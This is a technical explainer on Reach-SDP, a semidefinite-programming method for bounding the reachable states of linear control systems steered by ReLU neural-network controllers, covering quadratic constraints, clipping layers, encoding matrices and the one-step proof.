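# Reach-SDP: bounding the reachable states of neural network feedback loops by semidefinite programming

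## The problem: where can a system steered by a neural network go?

Reach-SDP bounds the states a control system can reach when a neural network steers it. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania developed the method in 2020 for linear, discrete-time systems. Given a set of possible starting states, it returns a set for each later time step that provably contains every state the system could be in at that step. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system cannot be in one at any of those steps. The name combines reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can get to, with semidefinite programming (SDP), the type of optimization used to compute the sets.

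### The loop

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. A list of numbers x(t), its state, describes it at time step t, and a second list u(t), the control input, holds whatever the controller can set. In Reach-SDP the plant obeys

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c

where the matrices A and B and the vector c are known in advance (they may also change from step to step). A cart on a straight track is a simple case. Its state is a position and a velocity, and its input is an acceleration. With steps of one second, the position grows by the velocity plus half the acceleration, and the velocity grows by the acceleration.

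The controller is a feed-forward neural network that computes the control input from the current state. Each hidden layer multiplies its incoming vector h by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative entries to zero. The result is max(Wh + b, 0). The last layer omits the ReLU, and its output is clipped to the actuators' limits. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, call the combination of plant and network a neural feedback loop. Each time step of the loop applies a function f to the state, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). The function consists of flat pieces joined at creases, which can occur wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value.

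Often the network is trained to imitate a slower controller, such as model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, MPC solves an optimization problem to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first input of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. It can take limits on states and inputs into account directly, but the optimization has to finish before the next input is due. For linear plants with quadratic costs, an engineer can solve the problem in advance for all states and store the answer as a table of regions, each with its own affine formula. But in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints, as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen explain in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026). A network trained on examples of the MPC's decisions has a fixed size and needs only a few matrix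 multiplications per step. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026), De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues used such a network to raise the control frequency from 1.4 to 1,000 decisions per second, and it swung up and balanced a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm.

De Baecke and colleagues note that plain imitation does not ensure that the network respects the original controller's constraints, so they add a safety filter to the last layer. Alsmeier and colleagues instead design the MPC to tolerate any input error up to a chosen size, then train a network whose error provably stays within that limit. This requires training data dense enough to cover the region of interest and limits on how fast the controller's output can change with the state. It also requires the engineer to design the original controller with the copy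 in mind.

Reach-SDP instead starts from the weights of a finished network, regardless of who trained it or how. The proof holds only for that network, so the analysis has to be repeated if the controller is retrained. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists guarantees of this kind alongside those that rely on an online safeguard and those that are only probabilistic.

### Reachable sets and what they can prove

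The forward reachable set R(t) holds all states the loop can be in after t steps when it starts anywhere in a given initial set X₀. It obeys a recursion:

R(0) = X₀, R(t+1) = f(R(t))

In words: push every state in the current set through one turn of the loop and collect the results.

Computing these sets exactly is hard. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it ever reaches a given target set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this even for a plant whose next state is simply the control input. Their ReLU network has three inputs and three outputs and imitates one step of a simple computer, so deciding whether the loop reaches the target set amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

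If the starting states form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, then the exact set of states reachable in a fixed number of steps is a finite union of polyhedra. This is because a ReLU network turns each polyhedron into such a union, and the linear plant maps polyhedra to polyhedra. But each neuron is either on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns to consider, and every further step can split the polyhedra again. The geometry usually rules out most of the patterns, but we don't know in advance which ones. Schilling and Zimmermann recount that the reachability question is NP-complete even for a single pass through a ReLU network, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

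Hu and colleagues therefore instead compute an outer approximation R̄(t), a set that is certain to contain R(t) and has a simpler shape, such as a single polytope (a bounded polyhedron) or an ellipsoid. The conservatism of R̄(t) is the part of it that lies outside R(t).

The property to prove is a reach-avoid specification. It consists of a goal set G, a time horizon N and an avoid set 𝒜(t) for each step, and it requires every trajectory from X₀ to be in G at step N without ever having entered an avoid set:

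R(N) ⊆ G, and R(t) ∩ 𝒜(t) = ∅ for t = 0, …, N

The method runs the same test with R̄ in place of R. If the test succeeds, the answer is "yes" for all the infinitely many starting states, because the true set lies inside the computed one and so also lies inside the goal and clear of the avoid sets. If R̄(N) extends outside the goal, the answer is "unsure", because the states outside may be real or may be excess that no trajectory visits. A definite "no" would require more, such as a set R̄(N) that misses the goal entirely. A "yes" applies only to the model at its time steps, not to the moments in between or to a real device that departs from A, B and c.

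The looser the sets are, the more often the answer is "unsure". Using an existing method to bound the network's output on its own, then feeding every input within those bounds to the plant, makes the sets very loose. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the controller is u = −x/2, and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. This procedure gives inputs in [−1/2, 1/2] and next states in [−3/2, 3/2], but the true next state is x(t)/2, which lies in [−1/2, 1/2].

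The bound is three times too wide because it pairs the state 1 with the input +1/2, which the controller produces only at the state −1. Everett and colleagues call this approach excessively conservative because the controller would not apply both of its extremes at every state. The excess grows with each step because it becomes part of the starting set for the next. After ten steps, the shortcut allows states up to about 58 in either direction, while the true set has shrunk to within a thousandth of zero. If the goal is [−0.6, 0.6], the loop reaches it after one step and stays there, but the shortcut never proves this.

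### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the loop from many random starting states is far easier than bounding its reachable states. Every simulated state is reachable, so a single trajectory that enters an avoid set proves the specification false. Searching for such counterexamples is called falsification. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) count it among the techniques with weaker guarantees than verification, because failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists.

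If one starting state in 10,000 leads to a crash, 10,000 independent random simulations have about a 37 percent chance of missing every such state. A ReLU controller could well have a small region of these states, since the slope of its output can change wherever two of its linear pieces meet.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the sampling approach by taking the convex hull of the simulated end states (the smallest convex set that contains them) and padding it by a margin ε. The padding is needed because the hull alone may miss part of the reachable set. The padded hull contains the whole set with a probability that approaches one as the number of samples grows, provided that the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant for the system (a bound on how fast its outputs can change relative to its inputs)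 and samples densely enough near the edge of the initial set. In a test with a neural network controller, the procedure was more accurate and much faster than earlier methods, so it is a very good way to estimate the reachable set. However, its guarantee is only probabilistic, while an outer approximation from Reach-SDP is certain to contain the reachable set and requires no assumption about how samples were drawn.

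### Quadratic constraints, multipliers and semidefinite programs

A quadratic constraint is an inequality of degree two that all points of a set satisfy. For example, all points of the interval [−1, 1] satisfy 1 − x² ≥ 0. In general, the constraint can be written as zᵀQz ≥ 0, where z is the vector x with a 1 appended and Q is a symmetric matrix that holds the coefficients. A function satisfies a quadratic constraint if the inequality holds for all pairs of an input and its output, and a ReLU satisfies several such constraints. The analysis then replaces the function with these inequalities. Anything that holds for all pairs allowed by the inequalities also holds for the pairs the network produces, so this is a relaxation, an easier problem whose bounds remain valid for the original.

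Reach-SDP uses the S-procedure to derive a new inequality from the known ones. The S-procedure relies on the fact that if several quantities are nonnegative, then any sum of them with nonnegative weights is also nonnegative, and so is anything at least as large as that sum. The weights are called multipliers.

The little loop from above shows the whole mechanism. Its next state is x/2, and the aim is the smallest number b that provably satisfies x/2 ≤ b. The only known fact is 1 − x² ≥ 0. So look for a multiplier τ ≥ 0 such that, for every real x,

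b − x/2 ≥ τ(1 − x²)

Within the interval the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the left-hand side is too, and b is a valid bound. Moving everything to one side gives τx² − x/2 + (b − τ) ≥ 0 for all x. This holds exactly when the symmetric matrix with rows (τ, −1/4) and (−1/4, b − τ) has no negative eigenvalues. Such a condition on a symmetric matrix whose entries are affine in the unknowns, here τ and b, is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimizing b under this condition is a semidefinite program. For this matrix, the condition is equivalent to τ(b − τ) ≥ 1/16 with τ positive. Setting τ = 1 gives the bound b = 17/16, which is valid but loose. The best choice, τ = 1/4, gives the exact bound, b = 1/2.

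The solver finds the multipliers together with the bound, so nobody has to guess them. Semidefinite programs are convex, so every local optimum is also global. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) describe these programs as solvable globally and efficiently, meaning that the solver either finds the best solution or shows that none exists.

The example came out exact because it had a single constraint. Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971 that the S-procedure is exact for one quadratic constraint, as long as some point satisfies the constraint strictly. With several constraints, it can be conservative. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives an example. If u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, then u and v are both at least 1, so uv ≥ 1, but no weighted sum of the four inequalities and trivially true ones yields this result. A neural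 network adds several constraints for every neuron, so we should expect some conservatism even when each constraint is correct.

### From a network alone to a network in a loop

The S-procedure is much older than its use on neural networks. According to Pólik and Terlaky, Lur'e and Postnikov probably used the idea first, in the 1940s, and it developed through work on the stability of nonlinear systems. Quadratic constraints later became a standard way to describe components too difficult to model exactly in robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with imperfectly known systems.

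Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, treated the activation functions of a network as components of this kind. They studied a network in isolation and asked whether all its outputs stay within a safe set, given a set of inputs. A typical case is an image classifier that should keep its label when every pixel changes slightly. Their LMI adds up three matrices, one for the input set, one for the activation functions and one for the safe set. If the solver finds multipliers that satisfy it, the network is safe. Later that year, in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, they adapted the approach to random inputs and computed ellipsoids that contain the output with a prescribed probability.

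In 2020 Hu and colleagues extended the three-matrix inequality to feedback loops. They described their method as the first based on convex optimization for computing the reachable sets of such loops. Earlier work had approximated the network by polynomials or rewritten it as a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches. The key change is that the third matrix now describes the plant's next state, A x + B u + c, instead of the network's output, as it did in the 2019 version. State and input therefore appear in the same inequality, and the network's constraints link them, so the solver can use the fact that the state 1 never occurs with the input +1/2.

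## Put the loop into the form the method needs

A semidefinite solver works only with matrices. If those matrices describe a slightly different plant or network from the real one, the solver can return a valid proof about the wrong system, and its output will not show the mistake. Most mistakes in applying Reach-SDP therefore happen before the optimization. An engineer has to supply a linear plant in discrete time, a network that includes the actuator limits, quadratic constraints for the initial set and for the neurons, and one vector of variables in which to write them all.

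### A linear plant in discrete time

Hu and colleagues model the plant as x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c, with no noise term, and leave nonlinear dynamics to future work. Engineers usually model physical plants with differential equations, ẋ = g(x, u), which they must linearize and discretize before applying the method.

Linearization replaces g near an operating point (x\*, u\*) by its first-order Taylor expansion,

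ẋ ≈ g(x\*, u\*) + F(x − x\*) + G(u − u\*)

where F and G hold the partial derivatives of g with respect to state and input. Discretization integrates this linear equation over one time step of length δ. Digital controllers normally hold the input constant between two decisions, and in that case the integration is exact:

A = e^(Fδ), B = J G, c = J (g(x\*, u\*) − F x\* − G u\*), with J = ∫₀^δ e^(Fs) ds

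For the cart on a track, F has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and G is (0, 1). Steps of one second give the cart model from the introduction, where A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is (1/2, 1).

Euler's method, a popular shortcut, sets A = I + Fδ and B = Gδ. For the cart it gives B = (0, 1) instead of the exact (0.5, 1). If the cart starts at rest and accelerates at 1 m/s², it moves half a metre in the first second, but in the Euler model it is still at the starting point. A reachable set computed from that model can easily exclude the cart's true position.

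The matrices may change over time, so the engineer can relinearize at each step around a planned trajectory to keep the operating point close to the actual state. Sometimes a change of input variables removes the nonlinearity entirely, as in Hu and colleagues' quadrotor example.

The model also assumes that an input takes effect as soon as the network has read the state. If the computation takes a full step, the plant receives u(t−1) at time t, and the engineer can enlarge the state to (x(t), u(t−1)). The enlarged plant is still linear, because x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t−1) + c and the second component of the state becomes u(t). Without this change, the certificate applies to a controller that responds faster than the real one.

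### Adding a bounded error

Linearization drops the higher-order terms of g, and a certificate that ignores them doesn't hold for the real plant. Suppose air drag decelerates the cart by 0.1 v|v|, where v is its velocity. Linearizing at standstill removes the drag entirely, because its slope at v = 0 is zero. To bound the error, suppose the computed set at step t allows speeds up to 0.5 m/s. The motor can add at most 1 m/s over the next second, and drag only slows the cart, so the speed stays below 1.5 m/s. The neglected drag is therefore at most 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225 m/s² throughout the step. Over one second, it changes the velocity by at most 0.225 m/s and the position by at most ½ × 0.225 = 0.1125 m.

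The engineer first finds a range of speeds that the cart can't leave within the step, then bounds the error over that range. A bound that holds only up to 1 m/s wouldn't be enough, even if the cart were slower than that at both ends of the step, because it could go faster in between.

With such a bound, the plant becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c + w(t), with w_min ≤ w(t) ≤ w_max

The term w can also cover wind or an imperfectly known mass, if the engineer can bound its effect on the next state. It can cover rounding errors in the controller too, because an error e in the control input shifts the next state by Be.

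This is an extension of Reach-SDP, not part of the published method, but it needs no new ingredients. Every component of w satisfies

(wᵢ − w_min,ᵢ)(w_max,ᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0

because both factors are nonnegative inside the interval. Fazlyab and colleagues describe boxes of network inputs by the same products. The engineer appends w to the vector of variables, gives each product a nonnegative multiplier and adds the weighted products to the inequality as a fourth matrix. The proof for three matrices only requires the terms for the initial set and the network to be nonnegative for every combination of values that can occur. The new term is nonnegative too, so the argument carries over.

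For a polytope, it is even simpler to solve the original program and add the effect of w afterwards. Each facet gives a bound on aᵀx(t+1), where a is the facet direction. Since w enters the inequality only through aᵀw, the bound rises by exactly the largest possible value of aᵀw. For the cart and a = (1, 1), the increase is 0.1125 + 0.225 = 0.3375.

The shortcut doesn't work for ellipsoids, because an ellipsoid widened by a box is no longer an ellipsoid. It also doesn't work for measurement noise, because the noise passes through all the neurons when the network receives x(t) + e(t) instead of x(t). In that case, e has to be one of the variables, and the first layer computes W₀(x + e) + b₀.

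Treating linearization error as a disturbance makes the bound somewhat looser, because w may take its worst value at every state, while real drag depends on the speed.

The closest precedents deal with different problems. Everett and colleagues include bounded process and measurement noise but compute their bounds with linear programs. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses semidefinite programming and allows for unmodeled dynamics and time delays in the plant. It describes them with integral quadratic constraints, which restrict a signal's behavior over time instead of at a single moment. However, it aims to estimate the set of starting states from which the loop settles at an equilibrium, not to bound the states at each step.

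### Actuator limits as two extra layers

The analysis requires the network to map the physical state to the physical input, but training code often rescales the data first. If the network was trained on S⁻¹(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean of the training states and S is the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations, then the first layer's weights W₀ must become W₀S⁻¹ and its bias b₀ must become b₀ − W₀S⁻¹x̄. The last layer needs a similar correction if the outputs were rescaled.

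Then come the actuators, whose limits clip the network's output π(x) to a box:

u = min(max(π(x), u_min), u_max)

Clipping is nonlinear, but two ReLU layers reproduce it exactly. Hu and colleagues use

z₁ = max(π(x) − u_min, 0)
z₂ = max(u_max − u_min − z₁, 0)
u = u_max − z₂

The first layer cuts off everything below the lower limit. The second measures how far the result remains below the upper limit, and stops at zero. There are three cases to check:

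- If π(x) is below u_min, then z₁ = 0 and z₂ = u_max − u_min, so u = u_min.
- If π(x) lies between the limits, then z₁ = π(x) − u_min and z₂ = u_max − π(x), so u = π(x).
- If π(x) is above u_max, then z₁ exceeds u_max − u_min, which makes z₂ zero, so u = u_max.

For instance, with limits of −1 and 1, a network output of 0.3 gives z₁ = 1.3, z₂ = 0.7 and u = 0.3. An output of 1.7 gives z₁ = 2.7, z₂ = 0 and u = 1.

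The network's last layer has no ReLU, so the engineer can merge it with the first clipping layer by subtracting u_min from its bias. Clipping then adds two neurons per control input. The input limits may change from step to step, but they must form a box. Hu and colleagues left other shapes, such as polytopes of permitted inputs, to future work.

In their preprint, Hu and colleagues arrange the same computation differently. They add u_min back after the first layer and let the second layer's variable be the input u itself. Both versions are correct, but they need different matrices later on, so using the layers from one with the matrices from the other means analysing the wrong loop.

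The layers are exact for any single state, but as Everett and colleagues point out, they can still add conservatism because the analysis has to relax these two ReLUs like all the others. An alternative is to describe clipping directly. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) did this for limits of −1 and 1 in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*. They fitted quadratic inequalities to points sampled on and off the graph of the clipping function, then kept the five that they could prove for all inputs between −5 and 5. The proofs use sum-of-squares certificates, which show that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it in terms of squares.

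They tried the constraints on a car's active suspension with a force limit of 100 newtons. The bound on the states lay inside the bound from an older, generic description of clipping. They didn't compare the constraints with the two-layer version, so it's still unknown whether Reach-SDP would benefit from the change. The engineer would also have to prove that the network's raw output never leaves the range on which the constraints hold.

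The model's input limits should match the real device's. If the real motor saturates and the model doesn't, the model may brake the cart harder than the motor can. If the model clips inputs that the real device doesn't, the device can receive inputs that the analysis doesn't cover.

### The initial set

The solver needs the initial set as a quadratic constraint. Take a polytope {x : Hx ≤ d}, where each row Hᵢ of the matrix H gives one linear inequality. Every state in the set satisfies dᵢ − Hᵢx ≥ 0 for all i, so the product of any two of these quantities is also nonnegative:

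(dᵢ − Hᵢx)(dⱼ − Hⱼx) ≥ 0

The inequalities x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1 define the interval [−1, 1]. Rearranging them as 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0 and multiplying the left sides gives (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x² ≥ 0, the constraint from the small example in the introduction.

A symmetric matrix Γ holds the multipliers, one for each pair. The weighted sum of all products is (Hx − d)ᵀ Γ (Hx − d), or, in terms of the vector (x, 1), the quadratic form of

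```
P = [  HᵀΓH   −HᵀΓd ]
    [ −dᵀΓH    dᵀΓd ]
```

All entries of Γ must be nonnegative. Requiring Γ to be positive semidefinite instead would be a serious error, because a positive semidefinite matrix can have negative entries, which would put negative weights on true inequalities. The diagonal entries multiply the squares (dᵢ − Hᵢx)², which are nonnegative for every x, inside the set or not, and so don't help to bound the set. Fazlyab and colleagues set the diagonal entries to zero.

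The products describe the polytope exactly if it is bounded and has an interior. A state that violated every inequality would pass all the tests, since the product of two negative numbers is positive, but such a polytope rules out any such state. Suppose that some x had Hx ≥ d, and let x₀ be an interior point, so that Hx₀ < d. Then H(x₀ − x) < 0, so one could travel from x₀ in the direction x₀ − x forever without leaving the polytope, which would make it unbounded. Every state outside the polytope therefore violates at least one inequality and strictly satisfies at least one other. The product for that pair is negative, which excludes the state.

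A polytope with p inequalities has p(p − 1)/2 pairwise products. A box in six dimensions has 12 inequalities and so 66 products, but the six that pair the lower and upper limits of the same variable describe it exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues found in their computations that the other products didn't tighten the bounds. For general polytopes, they suggest dropping a product when the boundaries of its two half-spaces don't meet within the polytope. Dropping constraints can loosen the bounds, but they remain valid.

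An ellipsoid is simpler. If the set is {x : ‖Lx + m‖ ≤ 1}, then every state in it satisfies

μ (1 − ‖Lx + m‖²) ≥ 0

for any μ ≥ 0. This single multiplier is all that the solver has to choose, and the matrix is

```
P = μ [ −LᵀL    −Lᵀm    ]
      [ −mᵀL    1 − mᵀm ]
```

For an ellipsoid with centre q and semi-axes r₁, r₂, … along the coordinate directions, L is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/r₁, 1/r₂, …, and m = −Lq. Software often stores an ellipsoid as a shape matrix, whose diagonal entries are the squared semi-axes. Someone who reads an entry of 0.0025 as the semi-axis, which is actually 0.05, certifies a set 20 times too narrow in that direction.

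The choice between the two shapes depends on where the set comes from. Separate tolerances for each sensor form a box, while a state estimator usually produces an ellipsoid. If that ellipsoid contains the true state with 95 percent probability, the certificate applies only in those 95 percent of cases. If the set has some other shape, the engineer can enclose it in a polytope or an ellipsoid, though the enclosure will include some states that never occur. The certificate does not cover any starting states that the enclosure leaves out.

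### The neurons

Let v be the number that enters a ReLU and y = max(v, 0) the number that leaves it. Then

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y(y − v) = 0

The first two hold because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as each of them. The third holds because y is either 0 or v, so one of the factors is zero. Conversely, the equation allows only y = 0 or y = v, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one, so the three conditions describe a single neuron exactly.

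Conservatism comes in when the S-procedure combines many neurons. A weighted sum of these statements never contains the product of one neuron's output with the input or output of another, so it can't express how two neurons move together. Hu and colleagues therefore add a slope constraint for every pair of neurons i and j:

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(vⱼ − vᵢ)

To prove it, we can assume that vⱼ ≥ vᵢ, swapping the two if necessary. A ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so 0 ≤ yⱼ − yᵢ ≤ vⱼ − vᵢ. Multiplying by yⱼ − yᵢ, which is nonnegative, gives the inequality.

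This may look redundant, since the three statements about single neurons already pin down every output. But the S-procedure can miss consequences of its constraints, as in Pólik and Terlaky's example with uv ≥ 1. A little algebra shows what the pair constraint adds. Because yᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ) and yⱼ(yⱼ − vⱼ) are zero, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is equal to

yⱼ(yᵢ − vᵢ) + yᵢ(yⱼ − vⱼ)

Both terms multiply a nonnegative quantity of one neuron by a nonnegative quantity of the other. These are exactly the products that were missing.

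Now collect the inputs of all neurons, including those of the clipping layers, in a vector v and their outputs in a vector y. With n hidden neurons and n_u control inputs, each vector has K = n + 2n_u entries. Every constraint gets its own multiplier:

| Multiplier | Constraint | Permitted sign |
|---|---|---|
| λᵢ | yᵢ(vᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 | any |
| νᵢ | yᵢ − vᵢ ≥ 0 | nonnegative |
| ηᵢ | yᵢ ≥ 0 | nonnegative |
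| λᵢⱼ | (yⱼ − yᵢ)(vⱼ − vᵢ) − (yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≥ 0 | nonnegative |

The multiplier λᵢ may be negative because it belongs to an equation, and any multiple of zero is zero. In terms of the vector (v, y, 1), the weighted sum is the quadratic form of the matrix

```
Q = [  0      T       −ν    ]
    [  T     −2T      ν + η ]
    [ −νᵀ   (ν + η)ᵀ   0    ]
```

T is a symmetric K × K matrix built from the remaining multipliers. With eᵢ for the vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere,

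T = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σᵢ<ⱼ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ

Multiplying out the quadratic form gives

2 [ yᵀT(v − y) + νᵀ(y − v) + ηᵀy ]

The last two terms are nonnegative because ν, η, y − v and y all are. The first term splits into the terms λᵢ yᵢ(vᵢ − yᵢ), which are zero, and the pair constraints multiplied by their nonnegative weights. So the expression is nonnegative for every input the neurons can receive, as the method requires.

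A multiplier with the wrong sign can invalidate the bounds. Suppose a programming error permits ν = −1. For a single neuron with input −1, and hence output 0, the expression then equals −2, so the constraint fails and any bound derived from it is worthless. Restricting the multipliers too much is safe. For example, Hu and colleagues describe T as positive semidefinite, which needn't be true when some λᵢ are negative. The proof never uses this property, and enforcing it could at worst loosen the bounds.

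The pair constraints account for most of the multipliers. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three control inputs has 70 ReLUs after clipping, which gives 210 multipliers for single neurons and 2,415 for pairs. The pair constraint holds for any two ReLUs, even in different layers, and the pairs across layers seem to be the useful ones. In Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments with networks alone, dropping the pairs within a layer did not loosen the bounds, while including pairs across layers tightened them considerably, especially in deep networks. They also found that most pairs were redundant, but could not tell in advance which ones.

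One can also give each product of nonnegative quantities, such as yⱼ(yᵢ − vᵢ), its own weight instead of making two products share one. Khalife and colleagues use a complete quadratic description of a group of ReLUs that includes all such products. Applying it to every neuron of a network at once would take too much computation, so they divide the neurons into small blocks and relax the description within each. Constraints that use known ranges for the neurons can also tighten the relaxation.

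Other activation functions need other constraints. The hyperbolic tangent, for instance, is a smooth curve, so no finite set of quadratic inequalities of this kind reproduces it exactly. A generic description uses only the facts that its graph lies between the horizontal axis and the diagonal and that its values stay between −1 and 1. Khalife and colleagues fitted and verified eight additional inequalities for inputs between −20 and 20. In their tests on random networks of 27 sizes, the generic description gave output ranges that were on average 39 to 95 percent wider than those from the tighter constraints, depending on network size. For the largest networks, with six hidden layers of 64 neurons, the tighter constraints increased the computation time from 18 to 378 seconds.

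The pair constraints require both neurons to apply the same activation function, but a controller with tanh neurons still has ReLUs in its clipping layers. If a tanh neuron and a clipping neuron both receive −1, their outputs are about −0.76 and 0. The left-hand side of the pair constraint is then about 0.58, while the right-hand side is 0 because the inputs are equal, so the constraint fails. The program may therefore pair tanh neurons only with other tanh neurons, and ReLUs only with other ReLUs.

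### One vector for everything

The constraints now exist, but they are written in different variables. The initial set uses (x, 1), the neurons use (v, y, 1), and the set to be computed uses (x(t+1), 1). Matrices can only be added when they refer to the same variables, so Hu and colleagues stack everything in one vector. For a network with two hidden layers, whose outputs are h₁ and h₂, it is

ξ = (x, h₁, h₂, z₁, z₂, 1)

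The next state and the neurons' inputs v don't need their own entries in ξ, because both are affine functions of it. The final 1 allows the constant terms to be included in a matrix product.

A change-of-basis matrix E recovers a shorter vector s from the long one, s = Eξ. Substituting this into a quadratic form gives

sᵀPs = (Eξ)ᵀP(Eξ) = ξᵀ(EᵀPE)ξ

so EᵀPE expresses the same constraint in terms of ξ. The value of the form doesn't change, and neither does its sign.

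E_in picks out the current state and the 1. E_mid produces the vector (v, y, 1) for the neurons. The outputs y are simply the entries h₁, h₂, z₁ and z₂ of ξ, and the inputs v come from the weights:

| Layer | Input v | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden layer | W₀x + b₀ | h₁ |
| second hidden layer | W₁h₁ + b₁ | h₂ |
| first clipping layer | W₂h₂ + b₂ − u_min | z₁ |
| second clipping layer | −z₁ + u_max − u_min | z₂ |

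E_out computes the next state. Because u = u_max − z₂, the plant equation becomes

x(t+1) = A x − B z₂ + (B u_max + c)

so the first block row of E_out has A in the columns of x, −B in those of z₂ and B u_max + c in the last column. In the preprint's version of the clipping layers, the last variable is u itself, and the entries are B and c instead. With the disturbance from above, ξ gains the entries of w, and E_out has an identity matrix in their columns.

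The loop from the introduction is small enough to write out in full. Its plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), its controller is u = −x/2, and the input limits are now −1 and 1. A ReLU network can represent this controller with two neurons, y₁ = max(x, 0) and y₂ = max(−x, 0), and the output −y₁/2 + y₂/2. The long vector is ξ = (x, y₁, y₂, z₁, z₂, 1), and the three matrices are

```
E_in  = [  1    0    0    0    0    0   ]
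        [  0    0    0    0    0    1   ]

E_mid = [  1    0    0    0    0    0   ]   input of neuron 1
        [ −1    0    0    0    0    0   ]   input of neuron 2
        [  0  −1/2  1/2   0    0    1   ]   input of clipping layer 1
        [  0    0    0   −1    0    2   ]   input of clipping layer 2
        [  0    1    0    0    0    0   ]   y₁
        [  0    0    1    0    0    0   ]   y₂
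        [  0    0    0    1    0    0   ]   z₁
        [  0    0    0    0    1    0   ]   z₂
        [  0    0    0    0    0    1   ]   1

E_out = [  1    0    0    0   −1    1   ]
        [  0    0    0    0    0    1   ]
```

For x = 1, the neurons give y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and the clipping layers give z₁ = 1/2 and z₂ = 3/2. The first row of E_out then gives 1 − 3/2 + 1 = 1/2, which is the correct next state. All three matrices use the same entry x, so each control input is tied to the state that produced it.

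The full program has one matrix row for each entry of ξ, or n_x + n + 2n_u + 1 rows, where n_x is the number of state variables. The small loop needs 6 rows. A plant with six state variables and three inputs, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, needs 6 + 64 + 6 + 1 = 77. The preprint omits the 2n_u in several places and swaps the dimensions of E, which needs one row for each entry of the short vector and one column for each entry of ξ. Its general formula for the computed set gives the matrices 2n_x + 1 rows instead of n_x + 1. These misprints don't affect the method, but code that follows them literally won't run.

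Errors that leave the dimensions intact are more dangerous, because the program still runs and returns a bound. A quick test catches many of them. It draws random states from the initial set, runs the real controller code on each, and fills in ξ with the resulting values. It then chooses random multipliers with the permitted signs and evaluates ξᵀ(E_inᵀPE_in)ξ and ξᵀ(E_midᵀQE_mid)ξ. Both must be nonnegative, apart from rounding, and E_outξ must match the next state from a simulator that uses the original differential equation, up to the permitted disturbance. Any failure proves that the encoding is wrong. A few hundred samples usually expose a swapped sign or a forgotten rescaling, but they can't prove the encoding right because they don't cover every state.

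## Solve for the set reachable in one step

An encoding that passes these tests can be given to the solver. The starting set, the network and the plant are all expressed in terms of the vector ξ, so a single linear matrix inequality can combine them.

### The theorem and its proof

Write x⁺ for the next state, x(t+1), and let a symmetric matrix S with n_x + 1 rows describe a candidate for the next set. The candidate consists of all x⁺ that satisfy

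(x⁺, 1)ᵀ S (x⁺, 1) ≤ 0

The sign is the reverse of the one for the starting set, whose quadratic form is nonnegative inside the set. The change-of-basis matrices turn P, Q and S into three matrices of equal size:

M_in(P) = E_inᵀ P E_in, M_mid(Q) = E_midᵀ Q E_mid, M_out(S) = E_outᵀ S E_out

Hu and colleagues prove that the candidate contains every state the loop can reach in one step if there are multipliers with the permitted signs for which

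M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left, call it M, has no positive eigenvalue. Equivalently, ξᵀMξ ≤ 0 for every real vector ξ. The proof takes six lines:

1. Pick any state x in the starting set, run the real loop for one step, and fill ξ with the resulting values.
2. The matrix inequality gives ξᵀM_inξ + ξᵀM_midξ + ξᵀM_outξ ≤ 0.
3. Since E_inξ = (x, 1), the term ξᵀM_inξ equals (x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1). This is nonnegative because x lies in the starting set.
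4. Since E_midξ = (v, y, 1), the term ξᵀM_midξ equals (v, y, 1)ᵀQ(v, y, 1). This is nonnegative because real neurons turned v into y.
5. Therefore ξᵀM_outξ ≤ 0.
6. Since E_outξ = (x⁺, 1), this says that (x⁺, 1)ᵀS(x⁺, 1) ≤ 0, so x⁺ is in the candidate set. The choice of x was arbitrary, so the same holds for all starting states.

In line 4, the network's inequality holds only for vectors whose hidden entries are the ones the network computes from x. The preprint by Hu and colleagues states it for all real vectors. If that were true, M_mid would have no negative eigenvalues, and adding it could never help to satisfy the matrix inequality. The proof doesn't need the stronger claim, because line 1 takes ξ from the actual loop.

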